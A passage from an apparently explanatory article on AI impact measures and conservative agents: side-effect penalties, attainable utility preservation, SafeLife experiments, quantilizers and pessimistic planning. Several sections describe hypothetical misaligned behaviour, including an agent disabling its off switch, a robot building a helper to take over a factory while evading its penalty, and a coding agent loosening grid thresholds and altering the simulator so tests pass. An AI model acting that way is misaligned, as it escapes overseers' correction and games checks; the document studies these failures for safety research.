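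With rollouts, the agent can detect that dropping the vase will break it. It simulates doing nothing after the drop and doing nothing instead of the drop, and the vase breaks only in the first simulation. But this assumes that the agent will do nothing more, which leads to mistakes like those in the database example. Suppose the agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points, and the effort of closing the door loses the agent 1 point. The agent receives the 5-point penalty when it opens the door, because the simulation leaves the door open. Closing the door wouldn't reverse that penalty, so the agent leaves the door open to avoid losing another point. If the baseline were never having acted, closing the door would reduce the agent's penalty by 5 points.

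The problem is worse when the agent is driving a car. Once the car has accelerated towards a red light, it will hit a pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so running the light brings no further penalty, while braking probably does. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline on a winding road, where the car would crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent could then spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy has proposed judging an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to a human. The same idea could give a safer baseline for impact, as long as a human is ready to take over.

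Krakovna suggests keeping the baseline of never having acted and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. If the agent got 2 points for every step in which the vase was intact, a penalty of 1 point per step would not give it a reason to break the vase. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of finishing the task. Some tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps getting rewards has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

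Lindner and colleagues suggest identifying the consequences of the completed task and keeping the agent from interfering with them. But the agent also needs to know which consequences count against it. Yudkowsky considers exempting everything that follows from the task and concludes that this allows too much. If the task is to paint all cars pink, people will notice their pink cars, which is fine. But if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, their spread also follows from the painting. The two cases are hard to separate without judging which consequences are good or bad, and a measure of pure change was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

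### Shared tasks and frozen worlds

Two agents can each calculate that their own actions have no impact and still have a large impact together. Suppose both are told to delete an archive, and each would finish the job if the other did nothing. Each predicts that the archive will be gone whether or not it acts, so each calculates an impact of zero, even though the archive would still exist if neither had run.

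That baseline solves the case if the designers know about both agents. But an agent could build a backup of itself early on so that, by its own calculation, its later actions make no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, though they call this a patch for one particular issue.

A penalty on change can also reward an agent for preventing change. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions can't disturb the weather, or one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been. Turner calls an agent "clingy" if it also stops other people from changing things.

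Christiano replied to this worry in the 2012 discussion. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the agent never accepts an expected penalty above 1, because it could do better by doing nothing. So it would not build the weather-control system if the penalty for building it were large enough.

But doing nothing may also have large effects. A commenter called Wedrifid imagines researchers asking a question-answering AI system whether a certain program will stop. The system foresees that its answer would prove a theorem that would lead to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer would also have large effects, because it would tell the researchers how important the answer is. The system then has a motive to interfere with what happens next. Christiano's solution was to count only effects in the next hour, destroy the machine and everything in it except the answer within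 that hour, and read the answer afterwards. Yudkowsky replied that all the safety in this example seemed to come from the time limit and the destruction of the machine rather than from measuring impact.

### Getting useful work out of a low-impact agent

Someone also has to choose μ. A cautious designer might start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent's first action may already be dangerous.

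Suppose a safe plan has a task score of 6 and an impact of 3. A dangerous plan has a task score of 10 and an impact of only 4, because the impact measure R misses most of the damage. With μ at 3, both plans score below zero and the agent does nothing. With μ at 2.4, the safe plan scores −1.2 and the dangerous one 0.4, so the agent chooses the dangerous plan. No value of μ makes it choose the safe plan, because that plan's task score is 2 per unit of impact, compared with 2.5 for the dangerous one. If R gave the dangerous plan an impact of 40, the agent would choose the safe plan for any μ between about 0.11 and 2.

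*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This removes much of the guesswork, but the guarantees don't limit how bad a single violation can be.

Some useful tasks need a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI system would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large change. So they use two systems, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the laser's x-coordinate, considering only worlds in which Bob is off, and Bob works out the y-coordinate, considering only worlds in which Alice is off.

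Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible values and the laser picks any missing coordinate at random. In the worlds Alice considers, a correct x-coordinate makes only a small change, raising the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand. The same is true of Bob's y-coordinate. Both systems are in fact running, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits. Either system would still be penalized for anything else it did on a large scale, such as escaping. The method relies on the same blind spot as the archive example, but here the designers choose the joint effect. It fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can meet, because each would then have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on.

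### Predicting what people would mind

In the comments on *Low impact*, Christiano proposes that, without defining impact, an agent could learn to predict whether a person would call a change problematic, and avoid changes that probably are. If the agent can recognise big changes, it can use their size as evidence. For example, if 1 per cent of big changes matter to people, a reasonable learner should predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1 per cent chance of mattering. Christiano also thinks learning has a better track record than working out definitions by hand, and doubts that low impact has a clean definition.

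Yudkowsky replies that a limited agent may be unable to tell harmless changes from disastrous ones, and would then flag far too many. Ten people who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones per day can review 440 items a day, so nobody would look at a disaster that the agent ranked 1,000th. He also worries about not knowing what the agent has learned, because a planner that searches for plans the predictor will accept may find one that the predictor gets wrong. People could at least examine how an explicit definition of low impact applies to new cases.

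No one has yet produced a precise definition of "change as little as possible" that works outside simple settings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that existing impact measures apply mainly to environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state. Yudkowsky's worry about search still applies to learned predictors, but designers can at least build Christiano's approach for an agent that works with files and email.

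Recent work on language-model agents mostly narrows what counts as a change. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) still compares each action with a null action, but only for outside systems named in a contract, such as financial ledgers and databases. An action counts if it alters the probabilities for at least one of these systems and the agent can't quickly and cheaply reverse the effect by itself. Limiting the comparison to named systems avoids the problem of butterfly effects, but it requires someone to list those systems.

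Penalties on specific harms have also had some success in training. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty on actions that a program can verify reduced destructive actions to a sixth of the level under training on outcomes alone, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a penalty made agents less helpful as well as less harmful. The agents could do each other favours, some of which would harm a team that was not present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

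## Can an agent protect future options instead of predicting outcomes?

A penalty can also measure what the agent could still do in the world, rather than the state of the world itself. Breaking a vase, for example, rules out every later task that needs it. Researchers developed several such penalties between 2018 and 2020, mostly for small grid worlds.

These penalties require less prediction when the agent chooses an action, because it has already learned what its situation is worth for each of several goals. A Q-value summarizes the expected future reward for a goal in one number. If an action would reduce the value of the goal "put flowers in the vase" from 1 to 0, it would affect the vase, the flowers or the way to them, and the agent can avoid the action without working out which.

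### One room and three formulas

In a simple example, a robot starts in the top left corner of a room three squares wide and two squares deep, and has to reach the top right corner. A vase stands between the two corners and breaks if the robot enters its square. Reaching the top right corner earns 10 points, and each move subtracts 1. The direct path takes two moves and scores 8, while the detour through the bottom row takes four and scores 6, so a robot that maximizes only these points breaks the vase.

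The room has 11 possible states, because the robot can be on any of the five other squares while the vase is whole and on any of the six squares once the vase is broken.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts the states that the agent can still reach. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) × sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

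where s is the state after the action and s′ is the baseline, here the state if the robot had stood still instead. From its starting corner, the robot can reach all 11 states. After stepping onto the vase, it can reach only the six with a broken vase, so the penalty is 5/11. The second move loses nothing more. On the detour, all 11 states stay within reach and the penalty is zero. With a penalty weight of 10, the direct path scores 8 − 10 × 5/11 = 3.45 and the detour still scores 6.

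Attainable utility preservation (AUP), proposed by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses auxiliary goals instead of states. The agent doesn't pursue these goals and only tests whether it could still achieve them. With n goals, the penalty for action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = (1/n) × sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the null action. (The 2019 version divides by the total value under the null action instead of by n, which makes no difference here.) Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals: to stand directly below the vase while it is whole, to reach the bottom left corner and to reach the bottom right corner. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it and 0 otherwise. Stepping onto the vase rules out the first goal, so the penalty is 1/3 and the direct path scores 8 − 10/3 = 4.67.

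AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off so that they can correct it. The agent can't achieve anything while it is off, so disabling the switch would make every auxiliary goal easier to achieve than if it did nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to this gain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder improvements that people want.

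The third formula is a reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat the current task as the first of two. The second task is unknown and starts from wherever the first one leaves the world. The agent receives an extra reward of

r(s) = β × D(s) × sum over tasks i of F(i) × V_i(s)

where β is a weight, F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V_i(s) is the value of the best attempt at it from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the formula treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. In the room, let the next task be to reach one of the 11 states, all equally likely. If delay doesn't matter (γ = 1), only the final state counts.

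| Method, with a weight of 10 | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Task score alone | 8 | 6 |
| Relative reachability | 8 − 10 × 5/11 = 3.45 | 6 |
| AUP with three goals | 8 − 10 × 1/3 = 4.67 | 6 |
| Future tasks | 8 + 10 × 6/11 = 13.45 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

The detour scores 2.55 points higher under both relative reachability and future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods produce the same incentives in a deterministic world if the future-task reward includes a baseline.

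Without a baseline, the future-task reward encourages interference. Suppose a person is about to eat a meal, and the agent can either do nothing or keep the plate away for good. The next task is equally likely to require an uneaten meal or an eaten one. With β = 10 and γ = 0.9, the future-task reward after the first step totals 4.5 if the agent does nothing and 8.55 if it keeps the plate, because an uneaten meal can still become an eaten one. A baseline corrects this by counting a task only as far as it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. The person would then have eaten the meal, so the task that requires an uneaten one no longer counts. Keeping the plate now earns 4.05, which is less than the 4.5 for doing nothing.

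Delay matters in practice because learning algorithms usually need to discount later rewards. Suppose each step of distance multiplies the value of an auxiliary goal by 0.9. Every move then changes the values a little, and AUP penalises the change. The four harmless moves of the detour add up to a penalty of 0.374, almost as much as the 0.384 for the direct path. With a weight of 10, the robot breaks the vase again, because the direct path scores 4.16 and the detour 2.26. No other weight would make it take the detour. The weight would have to exceed 200 for the detour to beat the direct path, but above 16 standing still scores better than the detour. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same weight, the penalties are 0.040 for the detour and 0.340 for the direct path, so the robot takes the detour. Turner and colleagues also found that low discount factors penalised movement heavily. In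 one of their tests the best factor was about 0.996, and performance fell at factors closer to 1 because the values became harder to learn.

### Tests in small grids

Checking whether the agent can return to an earlier state is not enough, as the box problem from Leike and colleagues' gridworlds shows. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, because an agent that pushes it back ends up on the other side. A penalty for being unable to return is therefore at its maximum on both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one, which wedges the box in a corner. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with this penalty scored 0 with every baseline, where 1 was the best possible score. Agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties scored close to 1, because these penalties are larger when the box is in a corner, where it rules out more states and goals than it does against a wall.

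Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five grid worlds. Each agent had up to 20 steps to earn a reward of 1, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for a side effect. By default, the AUP agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state.

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids a walking person | Leaves its off switch alone | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
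|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, one-step comparison | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-step version failed the off-switch test because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent will take the best actions later. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Disabling the switch now is worth 10. Waiting is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would give 10. Full AUP avoids this mistake by simulating what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing.

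The results in the table are weaker evidence of AUP's advantage over relative reachability than they appear. Full AUP had a perfect model of each world and planned nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains. The more surprising result was that random goals worked at all, and that as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

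Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward on the sushi, vase and box problems and on two puzzles in which boxes stand between an agent and coins. They compared it with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The comparison reward protected the vase but not the boxes, because the agent lost this reward anyway as soon as it moved a box or picked up a coin. The future-task reward with a baseline prevented all side effects and interference in the three simple problems and the smaller puzzle. On the larger puzzle, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An approximation with a small neural network handled that puzzle, causing 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. But it was less reliable on easy problems and still broke the vase in about 12 per cent of attempts.

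### SafeLife

These grids are tiny, and most contain one opportunity for a side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns none for green patterns, many of which are fragile. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

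Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and no penalty. The agents became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, but further gains in skill did not make them safer. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped somewhat on static boards. On boards where new cells appear at random, it gave the agent a reason to destroy the sources of those cells.

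Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got AUP to work in a larger environment than any it had run in before, using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, without anyone choosing what it should represent. Another network then learned the Q-values for this reward over a million steps. Finally, the agent trained on its task with the AUP penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps.

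| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a static board | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns from a static board | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns on a static board with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The agent penalized for changing cells caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. In the last task it usually earned none. Each AUP run took 8 hours of GPU time, compared with 6 for PPO.

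The agents were tested on the same levels they trained on, so the table doesn't show how well they would do on new boards. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28 per cent, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than using one, although more goals had helped in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

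These experiments used networks with only a few layers, tiny by today's standards. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife and trained a separate agent for safety alongside the agent that did the task.

### Protecting other agents' options

An agent can keep all its own options and still take away someone else's. For example, a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can get it back, but a shorter robot can't. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and proposes plans that protect others' options. The paper uses STRIPS, the simple planning language that Bylander analysed, so it assumes the planner knows every fact and the result of every action.

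In Klassen and colleagues' main example, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares on its way. The researchers tried protecting the facts of the world, the animals' goals, or the specific plans by which the animals would reach those goals.

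| What the planner protects | Changed facts | Blocked plans | Blocked goals | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Plans | | 1 | | 6.5 seconds |
| Goals | | | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

Protecting facts made the truck change fewer things, but this didn't help the animals. In another test problem, protecting facts reduced the number of changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable, so counting changes is a poor substitute for checking what others need.

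Protecting plans is stricter than protecting goals. If the truck cleans the right squares, the raccoon may still be able to reach the fountain, but by a different route from the one it had planned. Its plan has then failed, even though its goal is safe. Blocking a goal, however, also blocks every plan for reaching it.

To protect goals, the planner first completes the truck's task and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then takes each animal's role in turn and tries to reach that animal's goal, starting from the saved copy each time. Every goal it fails to reach adds a penalty, and the planner searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty. This takes more prediction than ordinary planning. In the tests, planning took at least ten times as long when the planner protected anything, even though the worlds were small.

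The method also considers only what another agent could do immediately after the truck finishes. It doesn't cover animals that move while the truck is driving, or a series of goals. Somebody has to list the goals and plans to protect, and the planner can't protect a vase if it has no fact that records whether the vase is broken.

### Choosing the goals and learning their values

AUP's results depend on the auxiliary goals, even though it doesn't need a list of other agents' goals. If the robot's three auxiliary goals were to reach the three squares in the bottom row of the room, and delay didn't matter, AUP wouldn't penalize breaking the vase, because a broken vase blocks none of those goals. Likewise, the AI system in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example would still release the poison if its auxiliary goals concerned only the mass of the waste.

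Random goals avoid this in a small grid, because each one gives a value to every state, including those where the vase is whole. They could still miss harms that barely affect what the agent can do. For example, an agent that leaks a private letter can probably achieve nearly all of its other goals as well as before.

Relative reachability covers every state but treats them all alike. Suppose a room contains ten breakable objects and the measure ignores how long it takes to reach a state. Breaking any one object rules out half of the possible combinations of broken and intact objects, whether it is an heirloom or a jam jar. The second breakage rules out another quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth, so an agent that has already broken several objects has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from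 human feedback. This would distinguish the heirloom from the jam jar, but people would again have to do some of the work of telling the agent what matters.

Calculating relative reachability exactly also takes far too much computation in large worlds, because it requires a value for every pair of states. The room with one vase has only 121 pairs, but a world described by 50 yes-or-no facts has more than 10^30. AUP requires only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, and a neural network can approximate them.

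The agent has to learn these values before it can use them to protect anything. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that this is a problem for all three methods. Values learned in a simulation may be wrong in the real world, and an agent that learns in the real world has no working check while it learns. They offer arguments rather than experiments, but Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent with AUP can make serious mistakes during training.

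A learned value is a stored prediction, so it can only reflect what the agent's world model includes. Suppose the coding agent in September had been given the auxiliary goal of building the live project. If it didn't know its script would follow the junctions, it would have predicted the same value for that goal with and without the script, so the penalty would have been zero. Schimpf and Fluri add that all three methods assume the agent can see the full state of the world. They think AUP may be able to relax this assumption, since an agent can learn values from incomplete observations. But the simulations that AUP uses to catch delayed effects become less accurate with every step.

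Naiff and Goel point out that as an agent learns more and its world model changes, its measure of impact may also stop matching people's idea of impact. They compare this to a person who loses their faith and no longer considers private blasphemy serious.

### Setting the penalty weight

The weight that worked in the room, 10, would be wrong for many other tasks. In the grid tests with AUP, reaching the goal ended the episode, so all auxiliary values fell to zero and the scaled penalty was exactly 1. The agent's net reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 minus the weight. This was 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67, but it was negative at any weight above 1, and the agent never finished its task. In SafeLife, where the default weight was 0.1, the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at still higher weights.

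Turner and colleagues' crate test somewhat supports starting with a high weight and lowering it gradually, since side effects appeared only at low weights. But Naiff and Goel warn that people may not notice when the weight has become unsafe if the agent foresees a long-term effect that they don't.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP to language-model agents. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores, for example from smaller language models, and penalises an action for the difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. Feedback then sets the weight on this penalty. With a target loss rate of 5 per cent and a step size of 1, each harmful outcome raises the weight by 0.95 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05. This keeps the long-run loss rate at or below the target as long as the default action is safe enough.

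### Building a helper

Power makes many goals easier to achieve, so AUP's penalty on gains should also discourage an agent from acquiring power. But AUP measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can get around such penalties by creating another agent.

Suppose a robot's task is to make blue widgets, and its only auxiliary goal is to make red ones. It has one machine, which could make 3 red widgets a day. If the robot took over the whole factory, it could make 100, and AUP would penalise the increase of 97. To avoid the penalty, the robot instead builds a helper that takes over the factory, uses every other machine for blue widgets and leaves the robot's machine alone. The robot can still make only 3 red widgets a day, so its penalty is zero, even though the people who ran the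 factory have lost control of it.

The trick works best against rules that limit the abilities an agent can gain, because the helper can have the new abilities instead. A rule against losing abilities is harder to get around. For example, if the helper took the robot's machine away, the robot's value for red widgets would fall to zero and the penalty would apply. AUP penalises both gains and losses, so a helper weakens only the penalty on gains.

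The choice of baseline can weaken the penalty. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, a robot can build a helper and then do nothing. From then on, the robot's behaviour matches the baseline, so it receives no penalty whatever the helper does. Simulating the helper's later actions could still result in a penalty for building it, but only if the simulation is accurate and the helper would change the robot's own options.

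Naiff and Goel describe two conditions for the trick to work. The robot must not control the helper once the helper starts acting, because the helper's abilities would then count as the robot's own, and building the helper must not bring a large penalty. They consider these conditions easy to meet, and add that the robot might not have to build anything if it could persuade a person to act for it. They also argue that power undermines relative reachability, even though that measure counts only losses. An agent that can replace any vase loses no options by breaking one, and a sufficiently powerful agent could change a great deal while keeping every state it measures within reach.

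One reply is to measure the agent's effect on the world instead of its abilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do by comparing forecasts. If the baseline is a world where the robot never started, everything the helper does counts as the robot's impact. But this requires the agent to forecast the world again. Another reply is to protect other people's goals, as Klassen and colleagues do, so that the loss of the factory counts against the plan. Somebody must then list the goals of everyone the agent might affect.

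## How can an agent be cautious about harms it has not foreseen?

A list of everyone's goals, like a list of harms, leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Another approach is to restrict how the agent chooses. The agent might stay close to what people normally do, prepare for the worst of several plausible worlds, or leave judgements about the distant future to somebody else. The resulting policy is conservative, giving up some expected reward to stay with actions whose risks are better known.

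### When skill is the danger

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason for restricting capable agents in particular. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it will probably do little harm, because even writing a change that the engineers accept takes some skill. In the harmful case, a very capable agent maximises a score based on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts itself down, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes earn an excellent score but put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

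Designers can correct the score once somebody has noticed the problem, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designers' preferences a fixed score must contain if a very capable agent is to maximise it safely:

bits needed ≥ K / p

Here p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. K compares v, the lowest value that does not count as a catastrophe, with u, roughly the value the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary goal:

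K = v × log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))

If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, K is about 2.3. If p is one in a billion, the score must contain at least 2.3 billion bits. K is divided by p because any particular safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the score has to identify a great many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome for the coding agent, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

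The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that this grouping helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if one group were "the lights stay on", a capable agent could almost certainly reach it, so p would be close to 1 and the limit would drop to a few bits. The theorem describes a way for skill to cause a catastrophe, but it does not establish how likely that is for a real grid.

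Their second theorem is more encouraging. However few bits the designers can supply, optimising some score to a limited degree does better than the best policy chosen in ignorance. The theorem assumes that some of the policies that look equally good in ignorance are better than others. A penalty for straying from those policies limits the agent's optimisation. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a good limit exists but doesn't show how to find it.

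### Sampling from the best ordinary plans

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that comes with a guarantee. Her agent starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans people would come up with, weighted by how likely people are to choose each. The agent ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original weight. With 1,000 equally likely plans and q = 0.01, it picks from the best ten. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the agent imitates the trusted distribution at q = 1 and picks the highest-scoring plan in it as q approaches zero.

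Keeping only the best 1 per cent makes each of the remaining plans 100 times as likely as before and every other plan impossible. (If the cut falls in the middle of one plan's share, that plan gets only the probability that is left over.) So no plan is ever more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Write D(a) for the original probability of plan a, Q(a) for its new probability and c(a) for the harm it is expected to do, which must not be negative. Then

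expected harm = sum over plans a of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum over plans a of (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under D

Suppose a plan drawn from the trusted distribution causes a disaster one time in a million. With q = 0.01, the agent's risk of causing one is at most one in 10,000. The risk is that high only if all the disastrous plans are among the top-scoring 1 per cent. If harm is unrelated to the score, the risk stays at about one in a million.

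The proof covers any harm that is rare in the trusted distribution, including one the designers never thought of. A maximiser has no comparable protection. If the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally likely plans is the one disastrous plan, a maximiser will certainly choose it, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it one time in ten. Carey shows that adding a penalty for unusual plans to the score is a poor substitute when there are many plans, because the agent still chooses a single plan and the harm may be concentrated in it.

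MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, notes that quantilizing is the best strategy under such a cap on harm. This is because, if no plan may become more than 100 times as likely, an agent gets the highest expected score by raising plans to the cap, best first, until the probability runs out.

The rule also makes it harder for an agent to get around the limit by building a helper, as the robot in the widget factory did. An agent that accepts any good enough plan might build a maximiser, since a maximiser will usually produce good results. But if people would build one only one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would build one at most one time in 10,000. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do it by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. This plan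 might rank highly on a flawed score, but people would hardly ever try it.

A smaller q raises both the score and the possible harm. Suppose the trusted plans, on average, score 50 points and do 0.1 points of hidden harm.

| Fraction q | Average score | Hidden harm, at most | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 65 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 70 | 100 | −30 |

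Keeping the top tenth gives the best guarantee here. In practice, the designers could not fill in the third column with much confidence, because they would have to estimate a harm they have not identified.

The guarantee also fails if plans can have large hidden benefits. If one trusted plan does 1,000 points of hidden good and another, equally likely, does 1,000 points of hidden harm, the effects cancel out and the trusted distribution looks harmless on average. But the quantilizer may keep the harmful plan and discard the beneficial one. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

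### The same rule at every step

The derivation treats a whole plan as one choice. An agent that observes the world between actions might apply the rule again at each step, and then the factors multiply. With q = 0.01, a sequence of actions can be 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely after two steps as in the trusted distribution. After three steps it can be a million times as likely, so the guarantee no longer limits a risk that was one in a million under the trusted distribution.

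For example, an administrator might take each of these actions in one job out of 100: moving the only backup to a temporary folder, emptying that folder and wiping the main disk. If these choices are independent, all three happen together in one job out of a million. Suppose that each action scores best at its own step, perhaps because it frees disk space. An agent that takes the top 1 per cent at each step will then perform all three every time and destroy all the data, even though each action is fairly ordinary on its own.

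To keep the overall factor at 100 over ten steps, the agent would have to use q = 0.63 at each step, which discards only the worst 37 per cent of actions. It could instead quantilize over complete policies. In a finite Markov decision process, a computer can find the best policy under a similar cap in time polynomial in the size of the process, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. However, the number of states is usually enormous.

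The multiplication is a worst case. If the harm at each step depends only on the action at that step, the risks add up instead. If the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million risk of an accident at each step, the expected number of accidents over 1,000 steps is 0.001 for the trusted distribution and at most 0.1 for the quantilizer.

The trusted distribution is hard to obtain. A very accurate model of a person may predict their actions almost with certainty, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. A less accurate model predicts a wider range of actions, but some of that range comes from the model's errors, which we have no reason to trust.

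Carey tested the idea in three games. In the first, the agent had to get a car over a hill but scored points for moving right. In the second, it had to make a one-legged robot hop but scored points for leaning forward. In the third, it played pinball, where trapping the ball between two bumpers earns points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human games, chosen from 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Ordinary learning agents exploited the flawed score in all three games and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better.

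The comparison with plain imitation was much less favourable. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theory gives a guarantee. That guarantee assumes exact sampling from a known distribution, but these agents were small neural networks trained on a limited number of games. With 380 games and q = 0.01, a quantilizer has about four examples to learn from.

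### Planning for the worst plausible world

A quantilizer assumes that people's usual plans are safe. An agent can also draw its caution from its own uncertainty. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that weighs many world models by how well they explain its observations. It starts with the most probable model and adds others in order until their combined probability passes a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these models:

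choose π to maximise the minimum, over the models ν in the set, of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π if model ν is right. The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy that is known to be safe. Roughly, the mentor takes over whenever the agent expects the mentor to do better than the agent can guarantee by itself.

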